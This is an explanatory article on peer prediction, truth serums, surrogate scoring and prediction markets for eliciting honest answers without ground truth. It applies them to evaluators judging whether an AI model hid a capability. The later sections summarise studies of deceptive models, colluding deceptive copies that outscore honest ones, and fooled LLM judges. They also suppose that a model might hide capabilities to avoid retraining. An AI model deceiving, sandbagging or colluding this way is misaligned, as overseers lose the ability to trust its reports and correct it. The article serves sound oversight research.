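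An evaluator who has seen the transcript does believe 25%, so saying yes earns a higher score on average. Under the Brier rule, it is higher by only 0.014, the square of the gap between the two predictions. The panel could earn more by agreeing to always say no, as each member would then average 0.98, compared with 0.87 if everyone is honest.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the asker to know any of these rates. Each member gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The score has two parts:

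- Information score: log(actual share of the member's answer / geometric mean of the group's predictions of that share)
- Prediction score: *α* × the sum, over all answers, of actual share × log(the member's predicted share / actual share)

The information score is positive for a surprisingly popular answer. The prediction score is zero if the member predicts the shares exactly and negative otherwise. The asker chooses the prediction score's weight, *α*.

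When the answer is yes, 30% of the panel says yes and the geometric mean of the predictions is 16%. With natural logarithms, a yes scores log(0.30/0.16), or about +0.63. The other 70% say no, compared with a mean prediction of 83%, so a no scores about −0.17.

Members don't know these shares when they answer, and answering yes loses about 1 point if the right answer is no, so an evaluator who is 80% sure of yes has to weigh both cases. The table gives the average information score each evaluator expects if the others are honest.

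| | Says yes | Says no |
|---|---|---|
| Has seen the transcript | +0.30 | −0.12 |
| Has not seen it | −0.47 | +0.01 |

Honest answers score best in both rows. With *α* = 1, the scores of the whole group always add up to zero, so the thirty yes voters gain what the seventy no voters lose. An honest group therefore earns no more in total than one whose members all agree to say no. With a smaller *α*, the honest group earns more.

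The guarantee holds when the group is very large, its members share a common prior, and their signals are independent given the right answer. Members who see the same signal must also have the same beliefs about everyone else. The rumour that made the surprisingly popular rule fail violates this last condition. If the seventy who haven't seen the transcript expect a 40% yes vote, a yes scores −0.15 and a no +0.09, so the serum rewards the wrong answer.

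Witkowski and Parkes later adapted the serum to groups as small as three, for questions with two possible signals. The asker takes one colleague's prediction of the share who will answer yes, and raises it if the evaluator answered yes or lowers it if the evaluator answered no. The asker then pays the evaluator for how well the adjusted prediction fits a third member's answer, and also for the evaluator's own prediction.

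### Peer prediction over many questions

When there are many similar questions, the asker can pay evaluators for agreeing more often than they would by chance, and evaluators need only give their answers. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes a version by Shnayder and others in which an evaluator earns 1 for matching a colleague on a question, minus the rate at which their answers to different questions would match.

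Suppose the panel judges a thousand test sessions, each with the same prior and the same chances of seeing a transcript. An honest evaluator says yes in 15% of sessions and no in 85%, so answers to different sessions match 0.15² + 0.85², or 74.5%, of the time. Answers to the same session match 77.5% of the time, so honest evaluators' pay averages 0.775 − 0.745 = 0.03. If everyone always says no, answers always match, whether they are to the same session or different ones, and the pay is 1 − 1 = 0.

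This correction also removes the penalty for reporting a rare signal. It subtracts the matches an evaluator can expect by chance, which are 0.15 for each yes and 0.85 for each no. Someone who has seen the transcript expects 0.25 − 0.15 = +0.10 from saying yes and 0.75 − 0.85 = −0.10 from saying no.

**Surrogate scoring rules** use the colleague's answer as an unreliable stand-in for the outcome and correct for its errors. Suppose the stand-in is a randomly chosen colleague's vote. Let *e*₀ be the chance that this colleague says yes when the answer is no (5%), and *e*₁ the chance that he or she says no when the answer is yes (70%). Let *S*(yes) and *S*(no) be what an ordinary proper scoring rule would pay for the evaluator's report under each outcome. Wang, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, give the payment as:

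- If the colleague says yes: [(1 − *e*₀) × *S*(yes) − *e*₁ × *S*(no)] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁)
- If the colleague says no: [(1 − *e*₁) × *S*(no) − *e*₀ × *S*(yes)] / (1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁)

Under the Brier rule, a report of 80% would earn 0.96 if the answer is yes and 0.36 if it is no. The formulas turn these into payments of 2.64 when the colleague says yes and 0.24 when the colleague says no. If the answer is yes, the average payment is 0.3 × 2.64 + 0.7 × 0.24 = 0.96. If the answer is no, it is 0.36. Both averages match the Brier rule, so the evaluator has the same incentives as if the outcome were known, even though the colleague is usually wrong when the answer is yes.

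The asker can estimate the error rates from the votes. Over many sessions, one randomly chosen evaluator says yes 15% of the time, two both say yes 3.75% of the time, and three all say yes 1.09% of the time. Only one pattern with two vote shares fits these numbers, with 30% voting yes in two-fifths of sessions and 5% in the rest. The asker can't tell from the votes alone in which of these two groups of sessions yes is correct. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the asker also knows whether yes is correct more or less than half the time. They prove that, with enough questions and evaluators, honesty is then the best strategy however the others report.

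| Method | What the asker must know | Group and questions | Assumptions about beliefs and signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | Nothing | Two members, one question | Common prior |
| Original peer prediction | The prior and the chance of each signal | Two members, one question | Common prior; different signals lead to different predictions |
| Bayesian truth serum | Nothing | Very large group, one question | Common prior; independent signals, given the answer; the same signal leads to the same beliefs |
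| Witkowski and Parkes's serum | Nothing | Three members, one question | As for the Bayesian truth serum, with only two possible signals |
| Surrogate scoring rules | Whether yes is right more than half the time | Many members, many similar questions | Independent signals, given the answer; each member uses the same strategy throughout |

### When everyone can see the same cheap cue

Except for output agreement and the original form of peer prediction, the methods in the table assume that members' signals are independent once the right answer is fixed. Shared information breaks this assumption, and Gao and colleagues show that evaluators can exploit such information, using the example of students who grade each other's essays. Reading an essay carefully takes effort, but anyone can see at a glance how long it is or whether it has many grammatical errors. Students could grade on these features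 alone and match each other perfectly.

The same thing could happen with the thousand test sessions. Suppose 40% of them last more than an hour, length has nothing to do with hidden capabilities, and all the evaluators say yes to the long sessions and no to the rest. They always match on the same session and match 52% of the time on different sessions, so they earn 0.48 per session, sixteen times what honest evaluators earn, without looking for a transcript. An evaluator who does look and reports honestly earns nothing on average, because the other votes are unrelated to what that evaluator finds. A surrogate scoring rule would also fail, because the asker would see unanimous votes in every session and conclude that the evaluators never make mistakes.

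Gao and colleagues consider payment rules that use only the members' reports and don't require the asker to know how the members' signals are related. They prove that no such rule can guarantee that honesty pays every member at least as well as any other equilibrium, because the asker can't tell the signal worth paying for from a worthless one. Liu and colleagues likewise say that it becomes impossible to elicit the truth without an outcome if members have side information they can coordinate on.

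It is less clear how often people would do this. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which participants reported truthfully under peer prediction and one in which they coordinated on uninformative answers. Evaluators who never meet may find it hard to settle on one cue, but they can converge without a plan if the same cue misleads all of them, or if they are language models with similar training.

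### Checking a few answers

If someone trustworthy can judge a few of the questions, the asker can pay for agreement with those judgments. Gao and colleagues prove that paying a flat fee for the unchecked questions makes careful, honest work the best strategy with fewer checks than any of the peer prediction methods they compared would need.

The example with long sessions suggests why. Evaluators who follow the cue earn 0.48 per session from peer prediction, and anyone who starts to report honestly loses that. The checks would have to make up for this loss as well as for the effort of looking for a transcript, whereas with a flat fee the checks only have to make up for the effort. Gao and colleagues say that a peer-grading system of this kind worked well in a large class over three years.

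Checks can still be expensive when the evidence is weak. Suppose looking for a transcript costs an evaluator $1 of effort. Revising the prior after the search raises the expected Brier reward from 0.760 to 0.788, so the top reward must be at least about $35 to make the search worthwhile. If the asker can check only one session in ten, the top reward must be at least about $350.

A scheme by de Alfaro and others uses fewer checks by arranging students in layers. Trusted graders check the top layer, and the scheme pays each lower layer by comparing it with the one above. Honesty is the only equilibrium, provided all students know their layer.

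None of this helps if no one can be trusted to find the right answer. For example, a trusted grader can reread an essay, but perhaps nobody can establish whether a model held back on purpose.

### Groups that mix experts and non-experts

The Bayesian truth serum assumes that people who give the same answer know the same things. But a specialist who searched for a transcript and found none would say no and put the probability of yes at 33%, while someone who never searched would also say no but still put it at 40%. The two would predict different answers from the rest of the group.

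*Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds* (Han, Ruan and colleagues, 2021) presents two payment schemes for groups that mix experts and non-experts, when the asker knows neither who the experts are nor how many there are. Experts can report a probability, while non-experts can choose from a short list such as "likely" and "unlikely". Because people may pick whichever form pays more, the schemes set the payments so that nobody gains by choosing a form that conveys less than they know.

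One of their building blocks pays two people who report probabilities *p* and *q*, when the prior is *P*:

log(*pq*/*P* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)/(1 − *P*))

On the panel, two reports of 80% earn +0.51 each, two reports of 33% earn +0.02, and one of each earns −0.13. Evaluators who agree on something unusual therefore earn far more than those who agree on what everyone expected. Someone who has seen the transcript expects +0.03 from reporting 80% and −0.02 from reporting 33%.

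These schemes handle members whose knowledge takes different forms, but they don't address the problem of the easy-to-observe cue. Han and colleagues assume that signals are independent given the outcome, and that everyone knows the prior and how likely each type of member is to see each signal. They define an "expert" as someone with a finer signal, who may be less accurate than a good non-expert.

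*Collective Revelation*, an earlier mechanism by Goel, Reeves and Pennock, was meant to reward honesty and give better-informed members more weight when no outcome is known. According to Waggoner and Chen, it covers only special cases in which the observations are independent.

### Finding the better forecasters without outcomes

An asker can also use peer prediction scores to choose whose forecasts to use. Wang and colleagues tested this on 14 sets of human forecasts. Four came from the Good Judgment Project, three from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, another contest on world events, and seven from Prelec and colleagues' studies of state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and art.

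For each set, they scored every forecaster against the others using each of five peer prediction methods. They then averaged only the forecasts of the top 10% or the top ten people, whichever was more. The table compares the results of selecting forecasters by surrogate scores with averages of the whole group. It shows Brier penalties, which here range from 0 to 1, with lower being better.

| Forecasts | Sets | Simple average | Extremized average | Top forecasters only |
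|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project | 4 | 0.081 | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 3 | 0.090 | 0.072 | 0.079 |
| State capitals | 3 | 0.191 | 0.245 | 0.098 |
| Trivia, skin lesions and art | 4 | 0.216 | 0.276 | 0.217 |
| All | 14 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.112 |

Selecting forecasters lowered the average penalty by 22% compared with the simple average. The improvement was statistically significant on eight sets, but the simple average was significantly better on one. Selection also beat the minimal pivot on all seven sets where Wang and colleagues could compare them, significantly on five, and it does not require meta-predictions.

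The gains are uneven. On the Good Judgment Project's questions, extremizing the whole group's average did as well as the selection. On trivia, skin lesions and art, the selection made no difference overall. Its advantage was clearest on state capitals, probably because someone who knows one obscure capital tends to know others. It never did as much harm as extremizing did on the harder questions.

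The five methods identified mostly the same people as good forecasters. About half of the people ranked in the top 30% by one method were ranked there by all five, and about 60% of those were among the most accurate 30%.

The forecasters in this test were not paid according to their peer prediction scores and had no reason to manipulate them. The results therefore show that the scores can measure skill when people are honest, but not that paying people by them makes people honest. Wang and colleagues also warn against relying on the scores when forecasters confer or are machine predictors trained on similar data. Like any track record, the scores can't identify who saw the transcript in a particular session.

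### Predicting other forecasters

Some forecasts concern events that are decades away, or what would have happened under a different policy. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) ask forecasters to predict what other forecasters will say. In an experiment on questions whose outcomes could be checked, forecasters assigned to this method were as accurate as those paid by a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends the method for long-range scenarios, as a supplement to ordinary measures of accuracy.

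Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if all the teams expect each other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on.

This argument works for evidence that any careful team would find. It doesn't work for private information, because reciprocal scoring is output agreement applied to forecasts. A panel member who has seen the transcript would report 45% if the others were honest, and 40% if they were trying to predict each other too. The experiment's result is what one would expect if the forecasters relied mostly on evidence available to everyone. To show that the method draws out an informed minority's knowledge, a study would have to give some forecasters evidence the others lack.

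### Letting a later forecaster stand in for the outcome

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, avoid this problem by comparing each forecaster with someone who knows more. Forecasters report one after another. After each report there is some chance that the process ends, and the final prediction then takes the place of the outcome. If a forecaster reports *q* and the final prediction is *r*, the forecaster's score is

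*r* × log *q* + (1 − *r*) × log(1 − *q*)

This is the logarithmic scoring rule with *r* in place of the outcome. Forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they expect *r* to be on average. If the last forecaster knows everything an earlier forecaster knows and more, that average is the earlier forecaster's current belief, since nobody can expect better evidence to move their belief in a particular direction.

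Suppose an evaluator who has seen the transcript reports 80%, and the next evaluator knows what this report implies. There is a 25% chance that the next evaluator has also seen the transcript, in which case the probability rises to 96%. Otherwise, it falls to about 75%. The average is 0.25 × 96 + 0.75 × 75, or 80%, so the honest report is best. Output agreement pulled the same evaluator down to 40% because a colleague who reports separately doesn't know about the transcript.

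The last few forecasters can't be paid this way because nobody comes after them. There is also still an equilibrium in which everyone reports the prior of 40% and expects the others to do the same.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, argues that the method is sequential peer prediction rather than a market, because everyone trades with an automated market maker. The review is more sceptical of ordinary prediction markets that pay out on their own final price, which it compares to a bubble with no underlying value. Researchers once settled a market on scientific replications this way because the replications were taking too long. The market had predicted 75% of the replication results correctly, but this is not evidence that markets without outcomes work, because the traders had believed that real outcomes would settle it.

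### When the reference knows less than the person being scored

The argument for self-resolving markets fails if the last forecaster can't understand or doesn't believe an earlier report. Suppose the evaluator who has seen the transcript thinks there is an even chance that the last forecaster will ignore the report of 80% and rely only on their own evidence. The evaluator expects such a forecaster to say 45% on average. The expected final prediction is then halfway between 80% and 45%, so the evaluator's best report is about 62%. Evaluators with more unusual evidence have more reason to tone down their reports, because they have more reason to fear that later forecasters will dismiss that evidence. If the evaluator can show the transcript as well as the number, later forecasters can take it into account, which removes the problem.

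Surrogate scoring rules can work even when the reference knows less than the person being scored, as long as its errors are independent and the asker can estimate them. But the payments vary more as the reference gets worse. If a colleague sees the transcript 10% of the time when the answer is yes, instead of 30%, the payment for a report of 80% is 11.76 when the colleague says yes and −0.24 when the colleague says no. The average payment is still right, but the asker needs many more questions before the scores mean much, and small mistakes in the estimated error rates have large effects. If the colleague is equally likely to say yes whatever the answer is, the formula divides by zero. Waggoner and Chen's lone expert is in this position, because the asker cannot reward the expert for telling the truth by comparing their report with the others'.

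## Can AI systems be rewarded for revealing what a weaker judge cannot check?

When no correct answers are available, people usually check an AI model by having a second language model grade it, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. This can fail when the model being tested is much stronger than the grader, because the grader can't tell a well-argued falsehood from the truth. In peer prediction, the weaker model instead reads one model's answer and predicts another's, so it doesn't have to identify which answer is right.

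### Predicting answers instead of grading them

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, turn this idea into a score for free-form answers. Several models, the participants, answer the same question separately. In each round, one participant is the source, another is the target, and a further model, which may be much smaller, predicts the target's answer. Qiu and colleagues call this last model the "expert", but it needs no expertise, and "predictor" describes it better. A round has four steps:

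1. The predictor reads three earlier questions with the source's and the target's answers, which show how the two tend to answer.
2. It reads the new question and the source's answer. The researchers then record the probability it gives to the exact text of the target's answer.
3. They repeat the process without showing any of the source's answers.
4. The source earns log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

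The participants take turns in both roles, and each one's score is its average reward as a source.

On the panel of one hundred evaluators, a yes from the source raises the chance that a colleague says yes from 15% to 25%, and a no lowers it to 13%. If the predictor knows these rates, evaluators expect a higher reward for answering honestly, whether or not they have seen the transcript. One who has seen it expects a reward of +0.03 for saying yes and −0.02 for saying no, while one who hasn't expects −0.04 for yes and slightly more than zero for no.

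Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed source helps to predict a poorly informed target, but not the other way round. With a perfect predictor, however, the formula gives the same reward in both directions. By Bayes' rule, learning one model's answer changes the probability of the other's by the same factor whichever comes first. Two models on their own would therefore tie on every question. The score can separate them only through their relation to other participants or through the predictor's mistakes. Qiu and colleagues report that the method often works with two participants, so part of its success probably comes from the mistakes small models make as predictors.

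### Training a deceptive model back towards the truth

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues assembled 37,079 questions in 85 subject areas, including mathematics, science and law, and used the known answers only to measure accuracy. They first lowered the accuracy of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. To repair it, they collected answers from four copies of the original model, one of which was told to deceive. The predictor was SmolLM-135M, which is about one-sixtieth the size of the Llama model. They then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score.

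This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on grades from a judge, whether the judge was SmolLM-135M itself or Mistral-7B, which is fifty times larger. But three of the four copies were honest, so the experiment doesn't show what the reward would do if most of the answers were deceptive.

### What happens as the gap widens

In a second set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues ran honest and deceptive versions of the same model, with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and checked how well each method's scores distinguished the two. Judges did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participants were more than a hundred times larger than the predictor.

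Their explanation is that a strong predictor can work out much of the answer alone, so the source's answer makes little difference. A weak predictor has to rely on the source, so an honest source helps it more and a deceptive one harms it more. The trend also appeared when the participants came from three different model families, and when the deceptive participant was a model that ordinary training on human feedback had taught to mislead people.

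Model size does not fully explain the results, though. In a further test, Qiu and colleagues counted how often the honest version of a model outscored the deceptive one. The honest version scored higher on 80% of questions when SmolLM-360M predicted the answers of the larger Qwen2.5-3B, and on 81% when Qwen2.5-7B predicted those of the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. It scored higher on only 44% when Qwen2.5-3B predicted the answers of the larger Qwen2.5-7B.

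Honesty also differs from correctness, since an honest model can be wrong. The next table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the predictor or judge | Peer prediction | LLM-as-a-judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
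| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The best predictor did about as well as a judge six times its size. But with the largest predictor, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome are naturally low, but that doesn't explain why this one is negative. Perhaps a right answer adds little when the predictor already gives it a high probability, while a wrong answer helps it predict other models that make the same mistake.

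The results also depend on the subject. When Qiu and colleagues averaged scores and accuracy within each subject, the correlation was 0.80 for mathematics and 0.82 for biology, but only 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. They recommend trying several predictors on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. The method therefore still needs some supervision, and good results on those questions may not carry over to questions people can't check.

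### What the guarantee requires

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants and predictors share a common prior, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. They also prove that this holds approximately for models with different priors if there are many participants and predictors and all their priors come from the same population. A large pool averages out the quirks of individual models but not a bias shared by the whole population.

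Both theorems concern honesty, meaning that each model reports its own answer. If several models have learned the same misconception from similar training data, their honest answers will share the error, help predict one another, and be rewarded. If only one model has the correct answer, it may receive a lower reward because its answer predicts the others' answers poorly. Models can also receive higher rewards by all following the same easily observed cue, such as the length of a test session, than by answering honestly.

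The theorems also consider only one participant deviating at a time, so they don't cover collusion, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. In a test with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B as participants and Mistral-7B as the predictor, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, they scored higher. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M as the predictor, honest answers still scored higher when two copies were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. With SmolLM-360M, a deceptive copy would on the whole have raised its score by answering honestly, even if the other deceptive copies didn't change.

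That incentive matters only if the score shapes the model's behaviour. The theorems assume that each participant maximises its score and nothing else. A model that benefits from hiding a capability, for example by avoiding retraining, might accept a lower score. Several models with the same interest could also support each other's false reports.

### Scoring reviews and judges without reference answers

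In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) apply the same formula to reviews of research papers, which have no single right answer. GPT-4o first rewrites a candidate review and a review by someone else in a standard style, and Llama-3.1-8B then estimates how much the first helps to predict the second. Two reviews of one paper will resemble each other simply because they share a topic. In a stricter version of the score, GEM-S, Llama is therefore also given the paper's abstract in advance, so that a review gets no credit for repeating it.

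GEM-S scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with an instructor's grades on about 180 student reviews, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o as a judge. But GPT-4o was easier to fool. Xu and colleagues replaced human reviews of 300 machine learning conference submissions with reviews that a model had written from the abstract alone. GPT-4o's grades rose by 0.72 standard deviations, while GEM-S scores fell by 0.57. Adding meaningless sentences also raised GPT-4o's grades but not GEM-S scores. GPT-4o was better at detecting missing content. When the researchers deleted every other sentence, its grades fell three times as far as GEM-S scores.

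Several large models outscored human reviewers at first. When Xu and colleagues also showed the predictor the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, human reviewers scored highest. The models had apparently gained much of their lead by repeating information that anyone could find in the paper, and the correction removed the credit for doing so.

This method works only if the reference reviews contain something original. Xu and colleagues warn that if all the reference reviews came from GPT-4o, the method might unfairly rank GPT-4o first. Qiu and colleagues use only language models as participants in their experiments, so the same concern applies there.

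Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, reward the judges instead of the model they judge. One model answers questions and three others each mark the answers as correct or incorrect. For every pair of judges, the method counts the answers that both mark correct (*a*), that only the first does (*b*), that only the second does (*c*), and that neither does (*d*). It then computes

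*ad* − *bc*

A judge that marks everything correct makes two of the four counts zero, so the result is zero however often it agrees with the others. The method computes this result for each half of a batch of questions and multiplies the two to get the payment. The judges adjust their marking over ten rounds to earn more, and the final mark is their majority vote.

With models of about 7 billion parameters, this method scored 70.7% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 60.0% for the best other method Chen and colleagues tried. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 18.1% to 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from random guessing among the four options.

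Chen and colleagues assume that the judges' signals are independent once the truth is fixed, because the judges run separately. But judges that run separately can still make the same errors, as the correlated errors of different models show. Two of the three judges are also versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and one of those two wrote the answers being judged. The three judges scored between 42% and 63% on MMLU at the start and between 68% and 69% at the end. Judges that learn from each other would converge in this way, and in this test they converged on better answers. If two of them had shared a misconception, the same reward could have drawn the third towards it.

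### When one model knows the answer but says what people would say

The hidden knowledge may also be inside a single model. Suppose people train a model to say whether test sessions reveal a hidden capability, and reward it for matching their verdicts. The model could learn to report what is true or what a person would conclude. These policies give the same answers when people are right. When people are wrong, only reporting what a person would conclude earns the reward, so more verdicts from the same people can't teach the model to report what is true. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to get a model to report what it has learned rather than what its trainers would believe.

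Asking several copies of the model doesn't solve this, because copies that all give the answer people would give agree perfectly. But one model's answers vary from sample to sample. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) use this variation to try to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's stated opinion. They sample 64 responses to one question and treat them as a crowd. Each response contains a true-or-false answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". The Bayesian truth serum then scores the responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

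Suppose the user wrongly insists that a statement is true, 40 of the 64 responses agree, and all 64 predict that 80% of people would agree. "True" gets 62.5% of the answers, which is less than predicted, so its information score is log(0.625/0.80), or −0.25. "False" scores log(0.375/0.20), or +0.63, so training favours the correct answer.

The same arithmetic would favour "false" if the user and most people were right, so the predictions have to become accurate during training. The serum's prediction score makes them accurate, and when Mytsyk and colleagues removed it, the reduction in sycophancy disappeared.

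Mytsyk and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, and tested it on 100 true-or-false questions. The share of answers that changed when a user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Two methods that train on correct answers did about as well with less computing power. The researchers trained each version only once, so the exact figures could shift with another run.

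The reward favours the model's own belief, which may be mistaken. It is also zero when all 64 responses agree and predict that agreement, so it does not train a model that always sides with the user to stop. A model that inverted every answer would receive the same reward as an honest one, though Mytsyk and colleagues expect training to avoid this because ordinary models start out close to honest.

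### Looking for labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for consistency across many questions instead of many answers to one. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, has a pretrained model label a whole set of claims as true or false without any human labels. It searches for the labels with the highest score on

*α* × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

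The first term is high when the labels all follow one concept that the model has learned, such as mathematical correctness. Labelling every claim "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, so the second term penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one problem as true. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time and repairs contradictions. It keeps any change that raises the score and, to avoid getting stuck, occasionally keeps one that lowers it. The model then trains on the finished labels.

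This method matched training on the correct labels in two tasks: answering questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and checking solutions to school mathematics problems. It beat training on crowd workers' labels at judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. The TruthfulQA result is encouraging for drawing out latent knowledge, because a model that repeated popular beliefs would do badly on that test.

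A harder test was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written, a task that models do better than people. People were right 60% of the time, while the method reached 80%, the same as training on correct labels. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with production-quality human labels, higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. These scores came from another Anthropic model's reward system, so they are weaker evidence than the blog results, which were checked against known answers.

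The method fails when the model has no prominent concept that matches the task. Wen and colleagues built a set of poem pairs in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as better. The model was told only to pick the better poem, and it did no better than chance. A failure would be harder to notice if the model had two prominent concepts that fit the task. For example, it could label statements by what people would believe instead of by what is true, and those labels could predict each other just as well as true ones.

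*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats this search, debate between models and repeated self-training as ways to find the set of answers that is jointly most likely under the pretrained model. Under the theory, these answers are preferable when there are too few labels to determine which answers are right, because the pretrained model is the best available approximation to the process that generated its training data. But a consistent mistake in the training data would also make wrong answers likely, and the theory gives no way to distinguish such a mistake from the truth.

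### Rewarding information that changes a prediction

Evan Hubinger proposed another approach in *AI Safety via Market Making* (2020). One model, the market maker, predicts what a person will believe about a question after hearing all the relevant information. A second model earns a reward for supplying information that moves this prediction. This continues until the second model can add nothing that would move the prediction further.

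The person doesn't need to know the answer at the start, only to judge well once the evidence is available. A misleading argument should also earn little, because a good market maker expects a later rebuttal to undo its effect. But the market maker is predicting what the person will eventually believe. If no rebuttal would persuade the person to reject a falsehood, the market maker does best by predicting that the person will believe it.

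*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends the idea from yes-or-no forecasts to other decisions. It starts with an example of why a judge shouldn't reward information immediately. The judge gives an event a 10% chance, raises this to 40% after hearing a persuasive claim, and lowers it to 20% after hearing further context. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the judge would value the claim alone at 0.31 and the claim with its context at 0.04. A model that knows both therefore gets a larger reward by leaving out the context.

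Their remedy is to wait until all the information is in, and then reward each item according to how much it improved the judge's decision. If the judge's final probability is 20%, the move from 10% to 40% made the estimate worse and gets a reward of −0.05, while the move from 40% to 20% gets +0.09. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, in equilibrium, the first model supplies information that no later model can profitably rebut, and the later models add nothing. A fixed number of models could collude to raise their total reward, so the process must let another model join and expose them.

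The same paper proposes a recursive information market, in which people buy information from competing sellers. Buyers can't value information before they see it, and have no need to pay for it afterwards. In an earlier design by other researchers, a language model inspects each offer and passes on only what it buys. In the recursive version, the inspecting model can also buy information about the offers.

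Suppose a buyer is choosing between rice and legumes, and one seller warns that raw legumes are toxic. The model inspecting this warning consults another seller, who adds that boiling removes the toxins. The model keeps both facts for the final decision, so the buyer can choose boiled legumes instead of settling for rice. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a buyer who doesn't yet know what the sellers will offer should expect to do at least as well with this procedure as with any other that uses only purchased information.

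These results are mathematical. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh built a working server for the market, but their paper doesn't test whether either mechanism makes real models more truthful. The proofs also assume a common prior and a judge who reasons perfectly, but a bad argument can sway both people and language models.

Even with a perfect judge, defending the truth can cost more than it is worth. In another of their examples, the right decision is worth one unit more than the wrong one. Evidence for the right decision costs little to present, a rebuttal that makes the evidence look wrong costs just as little, and answering the rebuttal costs 100 units. Presenting the evidence would draw the rebuttal, and no one would spend 100 units to answer it, so the first model withholds the evidence and the judge makes the wrong decision.

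## How does a market draw out private information, and when does it fail?

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts whose value depends on an uncertain event. A contract might pay $1 if an AI model turns out to have hidden a capability, and nothing otherwise. If the contract trades at 40 cents, the price implies a probability of about 40%. Someone with evidence that the probability is higher can expect to profit by buying, and buying raises the price. Price discovery is the process by which such trades move a price towards the value that the available information supports.

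Traders see every price change, so they can learn from each other before they trade. They don't have to predict anyone else's answer. Most prediction markets need a known outcome to determine what traders are paid. The exceptions are self-resolving markets, which pay according to a later forecast.

### One trade with an automated market maker

In a small group, a trader may find nobody willing to take the other side of a bet. Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) solves this with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, takes the other side of every trade, and adjusts the price after each one. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (2014) explains that the market maker's expected losses are a subsidy for collecting information.

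Let *y* and *n* be the numbers of yes and no contracts that the market maker has sold, and let *b* be a number that the sponsor chooses. With natural logarithms, the two formulas are:

- Cost: *C* = *b* × log(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))
- Price of yes: e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

A trader pays the amount by which the purchase increases *C*. Suppose *b* is $100 and nobody has traded yet, so the price is 50%. A trader believes the probability is 90%. The table shows what happens if this trader buys yes contracts until the price reaches 70%, 90% or 97%.

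| Final price | Contracts bought | Cost | Profit if yes | Loss if no | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84.7 | $51.1 | $33.6 | $51.1 | $25.2 |
| 90% | 219.7 | $160.9 | $58.8 | $160.9 | $36.8 |
| 97% | 347.6 | $281.3 | $66.3 | $281.3 | $31.5 |

The trader expects to earn the most by moving the price to exactly 90%. Stopping at 70% would leave profitable contracts unbought, while pushing it to 97% would mean paying more for the last contracts than the trader thinks they are worth.

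A trader's profit is always *b* times the logarithm of the ratio of the correct answer's new price to its old price. Each trader therefore earns the logarithmic score of the price they leave behind minus the score of the price they found. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) describes this as buying out the previous prediction.

The trader needs no credentials, because mistakes are expensive. Someone who moves the price to 90% when the true chance is 50% loses about $51 on average. The sponsor's loss is also limited. It equals the traders' combined profit, which is the same as the profit on a single trade from the first price to the last, however many people trade. If the market opens at 50%, the sponsor can't lose more than *b* × log 2, or $69.3.

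### The panel as a market

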